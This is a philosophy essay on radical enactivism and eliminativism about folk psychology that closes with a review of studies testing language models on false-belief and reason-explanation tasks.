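Weichold and Rucińska (2022), in *Praxeological Enactivism vs. Radical Enactivism*, agree that the object exists and has a size and weight, but say that seeing it as a kitchen table is already an interpretation, tied to the practice of eating dinner. A carpenter might see it mainly as a fine piece of work. They argue that if Hutto thinks the object is really a table that the child treats as a cave, he has to explain how she avoids confusing the two, which is hard to do without mental representations.

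Hutto doesn't seem to need an elaborate explanation of how a child can crawl under the table and growl at bedtime, then sit at it for breakfast. She has learned to do different things with the table on different occasions.

Their objection about order is more serious. They say that Hutto makes pretence depend on social practices, but that pretending probably helps children learn those practices. A child who has watched someone bake bread may start kneading a cushion even if nobody has shown her how to pretend to bake. If this objection is right, children pretend before or while they learn to conform.

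That would require Hutto to change his account of pretence, but it wouldn't imply that content comes before language. Weichold and Rucińska are enactivists too, and by "interpretation" they mean a practical way of making sense of one's surroundings, not an explicit thought. Their example counts against radical enactivism only if treating a cushion *as* dough means representing it as dough.

An experiment by the psychologist Alan Leslie gives some support to that stronger reading. Two-year-olds pretended to fill two toy cups with tea. Leslie turned one cup upside down, shook it, put it back, and asked which was empty. The children tended to choose the cup he had turned over, although both were empty. They had to keep track of what had happened in the game as well as what was in the cups. But two-year-olds can usually talk a little, so the experiment can't show that they could do this without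 language. Kneading a cushion requires less language, but a child could do it just by copying the baker's movements.

### Does the Hard Problem come back for language?

Lawrence Shapiro thinks words must get their meaning from thoughts that already have meaning, and asks how it could be otherwise. Hutto and Myin's longer list of sciences helps them answer him only if something on it can account for content, which covariation and biological function couldn't do.

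The best candidate is probably the girl's readiness to go closer and take back what she said, which frogs lack. Even so, it is hard to say what makes her word mean *dog*. If her mother has corrected her on 30 animals, those corrections fit "dog", but they also fit "dog, or fox that is too far away for anyone to check". More corrections would rule out some alternatives and leave others.

This is the same disjunction problem that arose for the frog. Rosenberg thinks it affects people's beliefs too, because natural selection and learning can't settle whether someone's belief is about crows alone or also about similar birds that the person never tells apart from crows.

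Hutto and Myin can answer that they are explaining how content arose and never promised a formula for what "dog" means. That seems a fair description of their project, but a follower of Ruth Millikan could likewise describe how the frog's signals evolved, call some of them false, and decline to give a formula for their content.

Hutto and Myin can still point out that the girl, unlike the frog, can say what she meant. If asked whether distant foxes count as dogs, she can say no. This is a good reason to treat her differently from the frog, but her answer uses other words, and the same question arises about what those words mean.

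### Is there a gap between people and animals?

Richard Menary objects that dividing minds into those with content and those without conflicts with the gradual course of evolution, as do Robert Clowes and Dina Mendonça. Hutto and Myin call the change from one kind of mind to the other a "kink", meaning a real change of direction in an unbroken line. In *Continuity skepticism in doubt*, Hutto and Satne (2017) also sketch how content could arise without a break in evolution. On this view, biological change can be continuous even if psychological change isn't. Children acquire content by mastering new practices, and cognition remains interaction with the world.

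Moyal-Sharrock agrees that there is no gap, but thinks there is no kink either. She regards language as a further extension of action, and says people differ from other animals in degree. One of her examples is an 11-month-old chimpanzee who sat down in front of his mother with his arm raised, the posture she used to put him in for grooming. Another is vervet monkeys, which give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes.

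Moyal-Sharrock's most direct challenge concerns the fall field cricket. Small males produce courtship calls that make them seem in as good condition as larger ones. She says this shows that animals can represent things falsely, which would give them content by Hutto and Myin's own definition. Hutto and Myin can reply that the call benefits the small male because females respond to it as they would to a larger male's, an explanation that doesn't require the call to be false.

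The vervets are harder to dismiss. In experiments in the 1980s, Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth repeatedly played one monkey's calls when there was nothing to call about, and the other vervets came to ignore her calls. Although they didn't make her take anything back, they were sensitive to whether her calls fitted the facts, not just to whether the group accepted them. This looks like part of what the girl does when she checks whether the animal is a fox.

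Moyal-Sharrock's examples from childhood are less troubling for Hutto and Myin. "Up" is a request, and a child who says "pain" instead of crying may just be expressing what she feels. These cases show how easily gestures turn into words. The kink comes later, when a child starts to make claims, so Moyal-Sharrock would need to show an equally smooth path from "up" to "that's a dog". There may well be one, since a toddler who points and says "dog" seems to be partly getting her father to look and partly telling him something.

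In a comment on Hutto and Myin's summary of their book, Carl Sachs worries about how cognition with content and cognition without it could work together in one person. He mentions chessboxing, in which players alternate between chess and boxing. Someone who sees an animal and judges that it is a dog doesn't seem to switch between two activities like this. Hutto and Myin can answer that there is only one activity, which has content because of the practice it belongs to. Similarly, a chess player checkmates her opponent by moving a piece, not by doing something separate afterward.

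### Could language have no content either?

Some enactivists think Hutto and Myin should have gone further. In *Why Radical Enactivism is not Radical Enough*, van den Herik (2014) defends "really radical enactivism", the view that neither basic cognition nor language represents anything. He argues that the main function of language is to coordinate what people do.

If a father shouts "Dog!" and his daughter steps back from the road, his tone, his outstretched arm and their past use of the word all help explain her response. Philosophers can work out what "dog" refers to by comparing many such occasions. Van den Herik thinks they then mistake the result of how people use the word for a property of the word itself.

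Van den Herik is right that speech involves much more than exchanging symbols. But Hutto and Myin don't accept his account because they think some of what people say is true or false. Suppose the brother and sister had both called the animal a dog and gone home without checking. They would have agreed, and they might never have run into trouble as a result. What they said would still have been false, because the animal was a fox. Van den Herik could reply that they would have run into trouble if they had gone closer, but that trouble would have been finding out that they were wrong.

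Rosenberg also denies that anything has content, but he thinks people are making useful but false claims when they attribute beliefs to each other, not merely coordinating. His main argument concerns a brain circuit that is supposedly about Paris. A red octagon means "stop" because people interpret it that way. If the circuit also needs an interpreter, a second circuit has to be about both the first circuit and Paris. The second circuit then needs its own interpreter, and so on without end.

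If the circuit needs no interpreter, Rosenberg sees no way for one piece of matter to be about another. He points out that IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* without any content of its own, and asks why a brain should need any. He suggests that the illusion of content evolved because early humans had to cooperate to compete with large animals on the savanna, and treating one another as having thoughts about things helped them do so.

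Hutto and Myin can agree with Rosenberg that the circuit has no content, because they never claimed it did. They disagree with him about language. He assumes that a sentence can be true only if its truth derives from a mental state in which a thought is compared with the world. The children in the field check what they said by walking closer, and it isn't obvious that they need an inner state of that kind to do so.

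Rosenberg regards the norms of such practices as conventions that solve practical problems, like driving on the left. Conventions could explain why the children check, but the animal is a fox whether or not anyone has a convention about checking. Hutto and Myin agree that truth does not depend on convention, and say that people who make claims hold themselves to the standard of truth. They have not yet explained in detail how people who only followed conventions could have started to hold themselves to it.

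Rosenberg has a worse problem of his own, because if nothing has content, attributions of belief can't be false and his theory can't be true. He admits this is "one very large problem" for his view, and says he thinks he can solve it but would need a few more pages.

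## Does treating folk psychology as a practice protect it from elimination?

Rosenberg rejects beliefs because he thinks nothing has content. The best-known argument for eliminativism doesn't depend on that. Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, compared folk psychology with alchemy and other discarded theories. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Folk psychology is an empirical theory, and beliefs and desires are things it posits.
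2. It is a poor theory. It leaves much of mental life unexplained, has hardly improved in over 2,000 years, and doesn't fit with the rest of science.
3. If a theory is this poor, the things it posits may well not exist.
4. So beliefs and desires may well not exist.

Hutto denies step 1. Step 4 is cautious because Churchland says the facts require only that people take elimination seriously, although he also calls folk psychology "quite probably" false.

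### Why Churchland calls it a theory

Churchland thinks that anyone who explains an action relies on laws, at least rough ones, that connect the action with whatever explains it. He compares a law of folk psychology with one from physics:

- If *x* wants *p*, believes that *q* would lead to *p*, and can bring about *q*, then *x* will bring about *q*, unless *x* has conflicting desires or prefers another method.
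- If *x* has mass *m* and a net force *f* acts on it, then *x* accelerates at *f*/*m*.

Churchland thinks the psychological law parallels the physical law so closely that folk psychology is obviously a theory. The physical law holds for all masses and forces and relies on a relation between numbers, while the psychological law holds for all propositions and relies on a relation between them.

For step 2, he points out that folk psychology tells us almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, memory, or how a fielder catches a ball on the run. He also says that we explain actions hardly any better than Sophocles did, and that we explain fewer things this way than people did when they attributed storms to the sea's anger. Meanwhile, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience have combined into a single account of human beings that has no obvious place for beliefs.

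### Rules without a theory

Hutto can answer the comparison with physics by pointing again to games like chess and cricket. Their concepts are linked, but nobody posited them to explain an observation. So a network of linked concepts need not be a theory, even if every theory is such a network. A rule of chess can cover every square on the board, as Churchland's law covers every proposition, without being a hypothesis.

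This suggests an argument that folk psychology is immune to elimination. Science eliminates things by refuting the theories that posit them, and folk psychology is not a theory, so science can't eliminate beliefs. Hutto doesn't put it this boldly in 2007, but he says in a footnote that he doesn't think the practice can usefully be compared with what a scientific psychology promises.

If he is right, much of step 2 also becomes less convincing. Chess players don't worry that their rules have barely changed in centuries or that chess can't explain the weather, and a practice of making sense of actions isn't failing when it doesn't explain sleep. Mental illness is a fairer example. When a man washes clean hands 50 times a day, his family wants to know why, and citing his beliefs and desires often does little to explain it.

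Hutto says that folk psychology isn't a game, and cricket shows why the immunity argument can't rest on rules alone. An umpire can give a batter out because the ball hit her leg and would otherwise have hit the wicket. The rule is a convention, but an umpire who applies it makes a claim about where the ball was going, and ball-tracking cameras have shown that umpires sometimes get this wrong. Someone who explains a person's action by giving reasons also makes a claim about something outside the rules, namely why that person acted.

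### Can a practice rest on a mistake?

Astrological consultation is a practice too. Astrologers learn it from other astrologers, it has its own rules, and clients may get sensible advice. But it depends on the false assumption that the positions of the planets at someone's birth shape her life.

Churchland's alchemists are an even closer comparison. He thinks the limited control they had over materials came mainly from lore they learned as apprentices, and that their theory followed their practice more than it guided it. They had real skill even though the spirits they called "mercury" and "sulphur" didn't exist. So Churchland could agree that children learn folk psychology as a skill, and that the skill often works, and still deny that there are beliefs. He even imagines a future in which neuroscience has eliminated beliefs but most people go on talking about them as before, so showing that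 the practice will survive doesn't answer him.

Hutto can reply that reason-explanations don't presuppose anything like the influence of the planets. When the friend says that the woman left the party because she thought the host had insulted her, he is going by what she said and did, not describing her neurons. He may change his mind if she tells him something different.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks folk psychology assumes that there are sentences in people's heads. But the practice makes other assumptions, including that people can usually say why they acted. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported that shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings tended to choose the pair furthest to the right. The shoppers said they had chosen it for its quality, and nearly all denied that its position had affected them. If most of the reasons people give were wrong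 in this way, folk psychology would be badly mistaken and Hutto's advice to ask people for their reasons would be poor, but nobody has shown that most are.

### Where the skill comes from

Hutto says that the source of the belief-desire framework doesn't affect its power to explain new cases. By the same reasoning, its source doesn't affect whether those explanations are true. A child who learns from stories that witches turn milk sour would be just as wrong if she had learned it another way. Churchland calls folk psychology a "culturally entrenched theory", so he can accept that children learn it from their culture's stories.

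Hutto could answer that how children learn a word is evidence about what it means. If, as he thinks, children grasp belief before they know how it combines with desire, then "belief" can't just mean whatever plays a certain role in a theory. Finding that nothing plays that role would then not show that there are no beliefs.

In the notes to his 2008 paper, Hutto concludes that if the narrative practice hypothesis best explains people's competence with reasons, philosophers can't defend assumptions about the mind by appealing to a theory that everyone shares. His *Presumptuous Naturalism* examines the programme of David Lewis and Frank Jackson, who work out what ordinary people are committed to and then check whether those commitments fit with science.

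Treating folk psychology as a practice removes one argument that people who talk about beliefs are committed to a theory that could be false. But people can be committed to a claim without holding a theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Lewis used "folk psychology" for the platitudes about the mind that ordinary people are inclined to endorse. Someone who had learned about reasons entirely from stories would presumably still agree that beliefs make people do things, and that platitude could be false.

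### What "because" means

Suppose the woman at the party was tired as well as insulted. She had two reasons to leave, but her friend says she left because of the insult. Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that the difference between a reason someone has and the reason she acts on must be causal. If he was right, the friend is making a claim about causes.

Philosophers still disagree about whether treating folk psychology as a practice protects it from elimination. According to *Rethinking Folk Realism About Beliefs*, Posłajko (2024) argues that people ordinarily think of beliefs as concrete causes of behaviour, while Curry (2018) agrees with Gilbert Ryle that explaining behaviour by beliefs means giving reasons rather than causes. Kalis suggests that Posłajko's arguments are more of a problem for philosophers who treat beliefs as causes than for ordinary people, who use folk psychology for many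 purposes.

Hutto could side with Curry. His notes describe reason-explanations as "normalizing, contrastive explanations". On this account, the friend explains why the woman left rather than stayed, and shows that leaving was normal given what she thought. But her tiredness would have made leaving normal too, so we still don't know which reason she acted on. Hutto's wording also sounds causal, since he writes that beliefs and desires are "responsible for" actions and "conspire to motivate" them.

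He would do better to accept a modest version of the causal claim. The friend may mean only that she would have stayed if she had realised the host was teasing somebody else, and that she would have left even if she hadn't been tired. The friend can have good evidence for both claims without knowing anything about her brain. Both could also be true if, as Churchland imagines, neuroscientists come to describe brain states as four- or five-dimensional shapes that sentences capture only in part. So neuroscientists could discover that no separate item in her brain was the belief without showing that her friend was wrong.

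This seems to be Hutto's best defence, but it doesn't make folk psychology immune to elimination. Whether she would have stayed is an empirical question, and the friend's answer could be wrong. On this view, folk psychology would survive because enough of its explanations are true.

### Is there a distinct skill to protect?

Churchland thinks people practise folk psychology but are mistaken. Matthew Ratcliffe (2006) doubts that they practise anything like what philosophers describe. He argues that people seldom, if ever, understand each other by attributing beliefs and desires to one another. He thinks understanding develops from their interaction, in which they form a single coupled system.

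Ratcliffe (2007), in *Rethinking commonsense psychology*, adds that when people do give reasons, they often mention the situation rather than anyone's state of mind. A woman asked why she left a party might say that the last bus went at eleven. Philosophers then fill in that she believed this and wanted to go home.

In a later paper, *There are no Folk Psychological Narratives*, Ratcliffe (2009) calls the standard account of folk psychology an "uninformative caricature" of how people understand each other. He thinks any statement of what ordinary people believe about the mind is already a debatable philosophical position. In his view, Hutto's hypothesis is a step in the right direction but keeps some of the standard account's unhelpful assumptions.

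This "new-order eliminativist challenge", as Hutto calls it, could do more damage to his position than Churchland's argument, because without a distinct skill with beliefs and desires, the narrative practice hypothesis has nothing to explain. In his review of Ratcliffe's *Rethinking Commonsense Psychology* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Hutto notes that philosophers disagree about almost everything to do with folk psychology, but practically all of them think it is an important part of everyday understanding.

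Hutto already accepts that people use folk psychology less often than philosophers suppose. But he maintains that accounts based on interaction can't explain how people make sense of reasons. For example, if Jane was late because she mistakenly thought the meeting was in a different room, the situation alone can't explain her lateness, because the meeting wasn't in that room.

Research by Bertram Malle, Joshua Knobe and Sarah Nelson (2007) gives each side some support. They found that people often leave out words like "I thought" when explaining their own actions, and are more likely to include "she thought" when explaining someone else's. This fits Ratcliffe's point about situations, but it also suggests that people mention beliefs when they can't assume a shared view of the facts.

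These cases show that people are skilled at attributing beliefs. Hutto needs evidence of a more specific skill, that of fitting a belief together with a desire. Jane's case is weaker evidence of that skill because everyone assumes she wanted to be on time. Ratcliffe could still say that philosophers impose the belief-desire pair on explanations that people understand in some other way.

If Ratcliffe is right, Churchland's argument threatens less of everyday understanding, because less of it depends on beliefs. In *Folk Psychology and the Bayesian Brain*, Dewhurst similarly distinguishes propositional attitude psychology from people's broader talk about minds. He argues that the broader talk is compatible with predictive processing, a theory on which the brain constantly predicts its own sensory input. That doesn't help Hutto, because folk psychology in his strict sense is the part that involves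 propositional attitudes.

### Beliefs as useful fictions

Fictionalists about folk psychology think that talk of beliefs is useful even if it isn't literally true. In *Fictionalism and the folk*, Toon develops this view from Kendall Walton's work on make-believe. For example, someone who says that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot is pretending that Italy is a boot, and by doing so she makes a true claim about where Crotone is.

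Toon thinks belief talk works the same way. When Ruth says that John believes planes can fly, she pretends that he has a certain kind of state inside his head. In doing so, she claims that John really is in some state, whatever it may be, that makes this pretence appropriate. Toon also retells Sellars's story about Jones so that Jones introduces a game of make-believe rather than a theory.

We can easily say where Crotone is without comparing Italy to a boot, but Toon doubts that we can always replace talk of beliefs and desires. If John wants to go to Madrid, he might run for a plane, take a ferry because he is scared of flying, or gaze at brochures because he thinks he can't afford the trip. Behaviourists tried to define such desires by what people do, and failed. Toon takes their failure as a sign that the pretence picks out a pattern we may have no other way to describe.

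Toon can say that belief talk is legitimate whether or not beliefs exist, so he doesn't have to join Churchland in denying that they do. He supports this with Daniel Dennett's imaginary headline "Scientists Prove Most Left-handers Incapable of Belief". Dennett thinks people would reject the headline however different left-handers' brains turned out to be, because left-handers plainly behave like everyone else. Toon concludes that belief talk never depended on inner causes.

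Hutto can agree with that conclusion and still reject fictionalism. Toon assumes, as a theory theorist would, that a sentence about John's belief, taken literally, describes an inner cause. If the sentence is about what John takes to be so, as he shows in what he says and does, it can be literally true and nobody needs to pretend.

Toon admits that fictionalism may also be incoherent, since pretending seems to require beliefs and intentions. He borrows a reply from Churchland, whose critics said that nobody can assert eliminativism without believing it. Churchland compared them to a seventeenth-century vitalist who argues that if vital spirit did not exist, anyone who denied it would be dead and unable to say anything meaningful. Churchland says that his critics, like the vitalist, assume the theory in dispute. But Toon uses pretence to state his own view, so he needs an account of pretending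 without beliefs more urgently than Churchland does.

In *Fictionalism about folk psychology*, Hutto (2013) advises defenders of folk psychology to show that eliminativist threats lack justification, rather than make concessions about whether beliefs exist. He considers and rejects an argument for fictionalism that starts from the idea that folk psychology is a narrative practice. Children may learn about reasons from fiction, but they also learn about real things from it, such as wolves.

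Hutto finds a different argument more compelling. It starts from Dennett's worry that there is often no definite fact about what someone believes. Toon quotes one of Dennett's puzzles, whether believing that 3 is greater than 2 is the same as believing that 2 is less than 3. Dennett concludes that beliefs are objective patterns but, in Hutto's phrase, only "mildly real". Hutto resists this conclusion too. He seems right to, at least as far as the puzzle goes, because Scotland's mountains are fully real even though there is no definite fact about how many there are.

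### What radical enactivism eliminates

In *The enactive approach*, Noë accuses Hutto and Myin of "reductionism and eliminativism". What they eliminate is almost the opposite of what Churchland wants to eliminate. Churchland expects neuroscience to dispense with beliefs, but he later describes the brain as representing the world through complex internal maps.

| | Churchland | Hutto and Myin |
|---|---|---|
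| Beliefs and desires of people who can talk | Probably don't exist | Exist, and have content |
| Processes in the brain, such as those behind vision | Represent the world, but not in sentences | Have no content |
| A baby's or an animal's perceptions | Represent the world, but not in sentences | Are directed at things but have no content |

Both sides reject the idea that babies learn by storing propositions. Churchland counts this as a failure of folk psychology, while Hutto and Myin can say that folk psychology was never about babies.

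Hutto and Myin think beliefs get their content from social practices, and they expect neuroscientists to find no contents in the brain. Together, these views mean that finding none would give them no reason to doubt that people have beliefs. It would worry the many philosophers who expect beliefs to match up with contents in the brain.

The combination is less secure on causes. If the processes that move the woman's legs have no content, it is unclear what difference the content of her belief makes to whether she leaves. Hutto and Myin might compare her belief with a banknote. A machine that accepts the note responds only to its paper and ink, but a shopkeeper hands over the bread because the note is worth ten pounds, a value it has only through a social practice. In the same way, the woman would have acted differently if she had believed something else. The comparison is helpful, but the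 shopkeeper knows what the note is worth. If nothing in the woman's brain has content, Hutto and Myin can't say that any part of it recognises what she believes, so they still have to explain how her brain came to respond in ways that fit the content of her belief.

Hutto and Myin also seem to apply different standards to brains and people. One of their reasons for denying content to frogs is that scientists can explain what frogs do without it. Churchland could say the same about people once neuroscience is advanced enough. Hutto and Myin would have to reply that the woman's friend couldn't learn why she left from a description of her nerves and muscles, so the reason to keep beliefs is that they explain actions. Hutto can say this because he denies only that reason-explanations are theoretical. But it again makes the case for beliefs depend on how well those explanations work.

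Their view also conflicts with some things people ordinarily say. An owner may say that her dog thinks it is dinner time, but on Hutto and Myin's account a dog has no thoughts that could be true or false. They could treat the remark as a loose description of how the dog is directed towards food, or as a useful pretence of the kind Toon describes. Either reading would let people keep talking this way, but the second would make Hutto a fictionalist about dogs' beliefs even though he rejects fictionalism about people's.

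## Can a language model learn reason-explanation from text alone?

People say that a chatbot thinks or wants something about as readily as they say it of a dog. Whatever they mean by this, a chatbot can explain why someone acted, which no dog can do. If asked why Little Red Riding Hood walked up to the bed, it will answer that she wanted to comfort her grandmother and thought the wolf was her grandmother.

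Learning reason-explanation from text alone looks like what Hutto had in mind in 2007, when he suggested that a simple pattern learner could find the belief-desire template in stories. He cited connectionist networks, and language models are very large networks of that kind. "Little Red Riding Hood" is a poor test of whether a model has learned the template, though, because many online retellings already explain what the girl was thinking.

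Even with better stories, a language model is only a partial test of Hutto's idea. He holds that children already have a practical grasp of wanting and believing when stories begin to teach them about reasons. They also have bodies, carers who look at things with them, and adults who correct their answers. A model has none of this in its main phase of training. It is then a pure onlooker, which Hutto thinks philosophers have wrongly taken people to be, and its only feedback is how well it predicted the next piece of text.

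A language model's success at explaining actions by reasons would be more informative than its failure. Success would show that a learner with enough text can do this without a body or a carer. If the model failed, Hutto could say that it lacked what children bring to stories. But success wouldn't show that the model learned this from stories, because its training text also includes psychology textbooks and philosophers' statements of the belief-desire principle.

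### Predicting, explaining and acting

Suppose that David leaves some wine in the garage and goes out to buy snacks. While he is away, Marta moves the wine to the fridge. Someone who understands this story could do three things:

- predict that David will go to the garage for the wine;
- explain why he went there, by saying that he wanted the wine and thought it was in the garage;
- act on this understanding, by telling David where the wine is or, if she would rather he didn't find it, by keeping quiet.

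Hutto's hypothesis is about explanation, but researchers have mostly tested prediction. A program can predict an action without being able to explain it. For example, one that had learned only that "people look for things where they left them" would correctly predict where David will look without connecting his belief to anything he wanted.

### The first claims and the altered tasks

In February 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that theory of mind might have emerged spontaneously in language models. *Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement of Human Psychology* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 93% on false-belief tasks in his work, about the level of a nine-year-old. Oddly, it puts the more advanced GPT-4 at the level of a six- or seven-year-old.

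One GPT-3.5 model's score fell from 93% to 20% because Kosinski made his test harder. For the version he published in 2024, a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks. Each had eight variants, including some in which the character was not mistaken, and a model had to get all eight right to solve the task. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks. The GPT-3.5 model's earlier score was high largely because the original test didn't check the model's answers about characters who knew the facts.

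Tomer Ullman, another psychologist, had meanwhile shown that the same generation of models easily went wrong when he changed the task. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) describe one of his changes in *Understanding Large Language Models*. In the standard task, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes that it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so that she could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 still answered that she would believe the bag contained chocolate.

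Ullman concluded that such models probably have no theory of mind. Pi and colleagues (2025), whose explanation Keller and Eisenmann also report, found that many of the errors disappeared when the implications of the change were spelled out, for example that anyone looking at a transparent bag can see what is in it. They therefore attributed these errors to trouble working out such implications rather than trouble reasoning about beliefs. This is a fair defence of the model's grasp of belief, but a weaker one of its ability to understand people, because Hutto requires a folk psychologist to take account of a person's circumstances, including what she can see.

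### Comparing models with children

*Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2023) compared 11 models with 73 Dutch and international schoolchildren aged seven to ten, and was one of the few early studies to ask for explanations. The children and models predicted where a character called Sally would look for her ball, then had to answer "Why?". Two raters gave each explanation up to two points, and the prediction was worth one.

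The researchers also rewrote the stories, first changing only names and objects and then inventing new scenarios. One test they used was Strange Stories, which is about remarks that people don't mean literally. In one story, a girl who wanted a rabbit for Christmas gets a pile of books and says she is very happy with them. The questions in another test involved mental states about other mental states, as in "Helen thought Sam did not believe that she knew the location of the store".

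GPT-4 and some other large models trained to follow instructions did better than the children overall, but most models did worse. None of the four base models, which had only learned to predict text, reached the children's level. Rewriting the stories made little difference to large models' scores on Strange Stories. However, even GPT-4 fell well below the children on a completely new story about what one character believes another believes.

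The children's scores are a weaker benchmark than they seem. The seven- and eight-year-olds, who had to read the stories on a screen and type their answers, scored only 45% on the simplest task. Most five-year-olds pass that task when an adult asks the question aloud. Van Duijn and colleagues think the reading and typing lowered the children's scores.

A model could also earn full marks without fitting a belief and a desire together, as Hutto's idea of understanding reasons requires. On the ball story, an answer got full marks for saying that Sally thinks the ball is where she left it, with no mention of what she wants. On the Christmas story, the model answer was that the girl wanted to spare her parents' feelings, with no mention of what she believed would hurt them. Each answer gives half of a reason and leaves the listener to supply the rest, as most everyday explanations do.

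### Forty-one open-weight models

Many of the early studies tested a few commercial models whose makers disclose little about how they trained them. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) instead tested 41 open-weight models, whose numerical settings anyone can download, from five families (Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5). Some were base models, and others had been further trained to follow instructions.

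The story of David and the wine is one of their 12 scenarios. Each had 16 versions, making 192 passages. David is away when Marta moves the wine in half of the versions of his story, and watches her in the other half. Half end with an explicit mention of belief ("David thinks the wine is in the ...") and half with an action ("David goes to get the wine from the ..."). The researchers also varied the order in which the passage mentioned the places, so that a model couldn't succeed just by favouring whichever place came first or last.

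They did not ask the models any questions in the main experiment. They measured how probable each model made "garage" and "fridge" as the next word, and calculated the log-odds:

log-odds = log₂ (P(original place) / P(new place))

A positive number means that the model favours the garage, and a negative number that it favours the fridge. (Any base for the logarithm gives the same sign.) The table applies this to two imaginary models, with invented probabilities:

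| Model | Where David was | P(garage) | P(fridge) | Log-odds | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Away | 0.40 | 0.10 | +2 | Yes |
| A | Watching | 0.10 | 0.20 | −1 | Yes |
| B | Away | 0.20 | 0.40 | −1 | No |
| B | Watching | 0.05 | 0.40 | −3 | Yes |

Model B always favours the fridge, where the wine really is, so its prediction about David is wrong when he was away. But it favours the fridge less strongly in that version, so what David saw does affect its predictions. Trott and colleagues call this sensitivity, which a model can show without being accurate.

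Across all the passages, 14 of the 41 models (34%) were reliably sensitive to what the character had seen. The models' average accuracy was 56.4%, not much better than guessing. The best models, versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, reached about 74.5%. In a comparison group of 613 people, who each read one passage and completed its last sentence, 82.7% were right.

The 34% figure depends heavily on which models the researchers chose. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in size, and many of the 41 models were small. When the researchers added seven larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, all seven were sensitive. But none was more accurate than the best OLMo 2 model, so size alone did not close the gap with people.

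The researchers also found that the models' probabilities could not fully account for people's answers. For every model, adding whether David had seen the move improved predictions of what people would say. Even the best model's log-odds explained only 26% of the variation in people's answers from passage to passage.

### What the word "thinks" does

Both models and people were more likely to choose the wine's original place when the passage ended with "David thinks" than when it ended with an action. This tendency makes their answers more accurate when David is mistaken about where the wine is, but it leads to errors when he has watched Marta move it.

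A plausible reason is that a speaker who is sure the wine is in the fridge would normally say that David *knows* it is there. A speaker who chooses "thinks" hints that David may be wrong. A learner could pick this up from text in which people often use "thinks" for doubtful or false claims.

On this measure people were in the middle of the range, with a larger effect than about half the models. Trott and colleagues conclude that the statistics of language could in principle explain people's bias about "thinks", but not their sensitivity to what David saw. The first claim is weaker than it sounds, because the models varied so much, with some showing the opposite bias, that almost any moderate effect would have fallen within their range. The second is stronger, because people were more sensitive than every model.

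In the first pattern, the text includes the word "thinks", and what follows it is false often enough for the word to be a useful cue. In the second, a learner has to connect what David saw, which is described over several sentences, with where he goes. This difference matters for Hutto because the belief-desire template is more like the second pattern, since stories often leave out either the belief or the desire.

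### How the ability develops during training

In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) gave the same passages to copies of OLMo 2 and Pythia models saved at different points in training. This let them see when success appeared, much as psychologists do by testing children of different ages.

The models improved much only when they were large and had trained on a great deal of text. Pythia models, trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), stayed at chance even with 12 billion parameters. The smallest OLMo 2 model trained on about 4 trillion tokens but also improved little. The two larger OLMo 2 models did improve, late in the main phase of training.

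Part of the late improvement may have been a growing tendency to choose the original place, the garage, whatever David had seen. In the 13-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose suddenly on passages where David was away and the ending mentioned only an action. At about the same time, it fell on passages where David had watched the move and the ending used the word "thinks". Both changes moved the model's predictions towards the garage. Further training on sample answers and on people's preferences then markedly improved accuracy on the first kind of passage, but did not reverse the fall on the second.

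Rivière and colleagues also tested whether the models kept track of where the wine was at the start and the end, who put it in the garage, and who moved it. The 13-billion model generally improved on these factual questions before it improved on false belief, and it ended up better at the factual ones. Children seem to show a similar order, since most of those who answered wrongly about Maxi remembered where his chocolate had been.

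In other ways, the model handled the story inconsistently. It could identify Marta as the person who had moved the wine, but when completing "Marta thinks the wine is in the ...", it gave the garage a higher probability. It made Marta's choice of the garage more likely in the versions where *David* was away, as though she shared his ignorance. It also tended to name Marta as the person who first put the wine in the garage. A child who made these mistakes would seem to understand some aspects of belief without having connected them.

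Rivière and colleagues report that Tom Kouwenhoven and others found that OLMo 2 mastered syntax long before it succeeded with false beliefs. In Jill de Villiers's view, that-clauses give children a way to represent mistakes. The finding suggests that grammar in general is not enough for a learner to use such a representation, although it doesn't single out that-clauses.

### Models that reason before answering

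Since 2024, developers have also trained models to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, by rewarding correct answers to problems that a computer can check, such as mathematics. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, gave four of these reasoning models the tests that van Duijn had used in 2023. They also tested Claude, Anthropic's model, with its reasoning switched off.

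The old tests had become easy for the models. All of them got full marks on the simple false-belief stories, and only one lost marks on the harder stories about beliefs about beliefs. GPT-5 gave perfect answers and explanations on Strange Stories. Because the tests are well known, de Haan and colleagues wrote 14 new questions based on Ullman's changes. On these, Claude scored 10 with reasoning and 7 without.

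All the models still did badly when the task was changed to make the container transparent or to put the object on top of something rather than inside it. For example, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school. Lin moves it onto a suitcase, and Adu comes back. Claude labelled this a "classic false belief task" and predicted that Adu would look on the chest, although he would presumably see the flower as soon as he came in.

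De Haan and colleagues suggest that people find such cases easy because they picture the scene. They don't report how people did on the new questions, so it is unclear how easy those questions are. Still, a model that classifies a story by type and then gives the usual answer is not taking into account the circumstances of the particular person in it.

The same weakness appears in two models' explanation of a Strange Story. A boy is cleaning the kitchen when a bag of flour explodes. His father walks in and says, "Wow, everything is so clean now!" Claude and Grok 3 mini considered sarcasm but concluded that the father had not noticed the mess. Their explanation fits the template, since it says he made the remark because he believed the kitchen was clean, but it isn't believable because he was standing in a room covered in flour. Here the models lacked the sensitivity to circumstances that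 Hutto lists alongside the template.

De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already find, rather than giving them a new way of understanding minds. Their evidence is indirect, because they did not compare the reasoning models with their base models.

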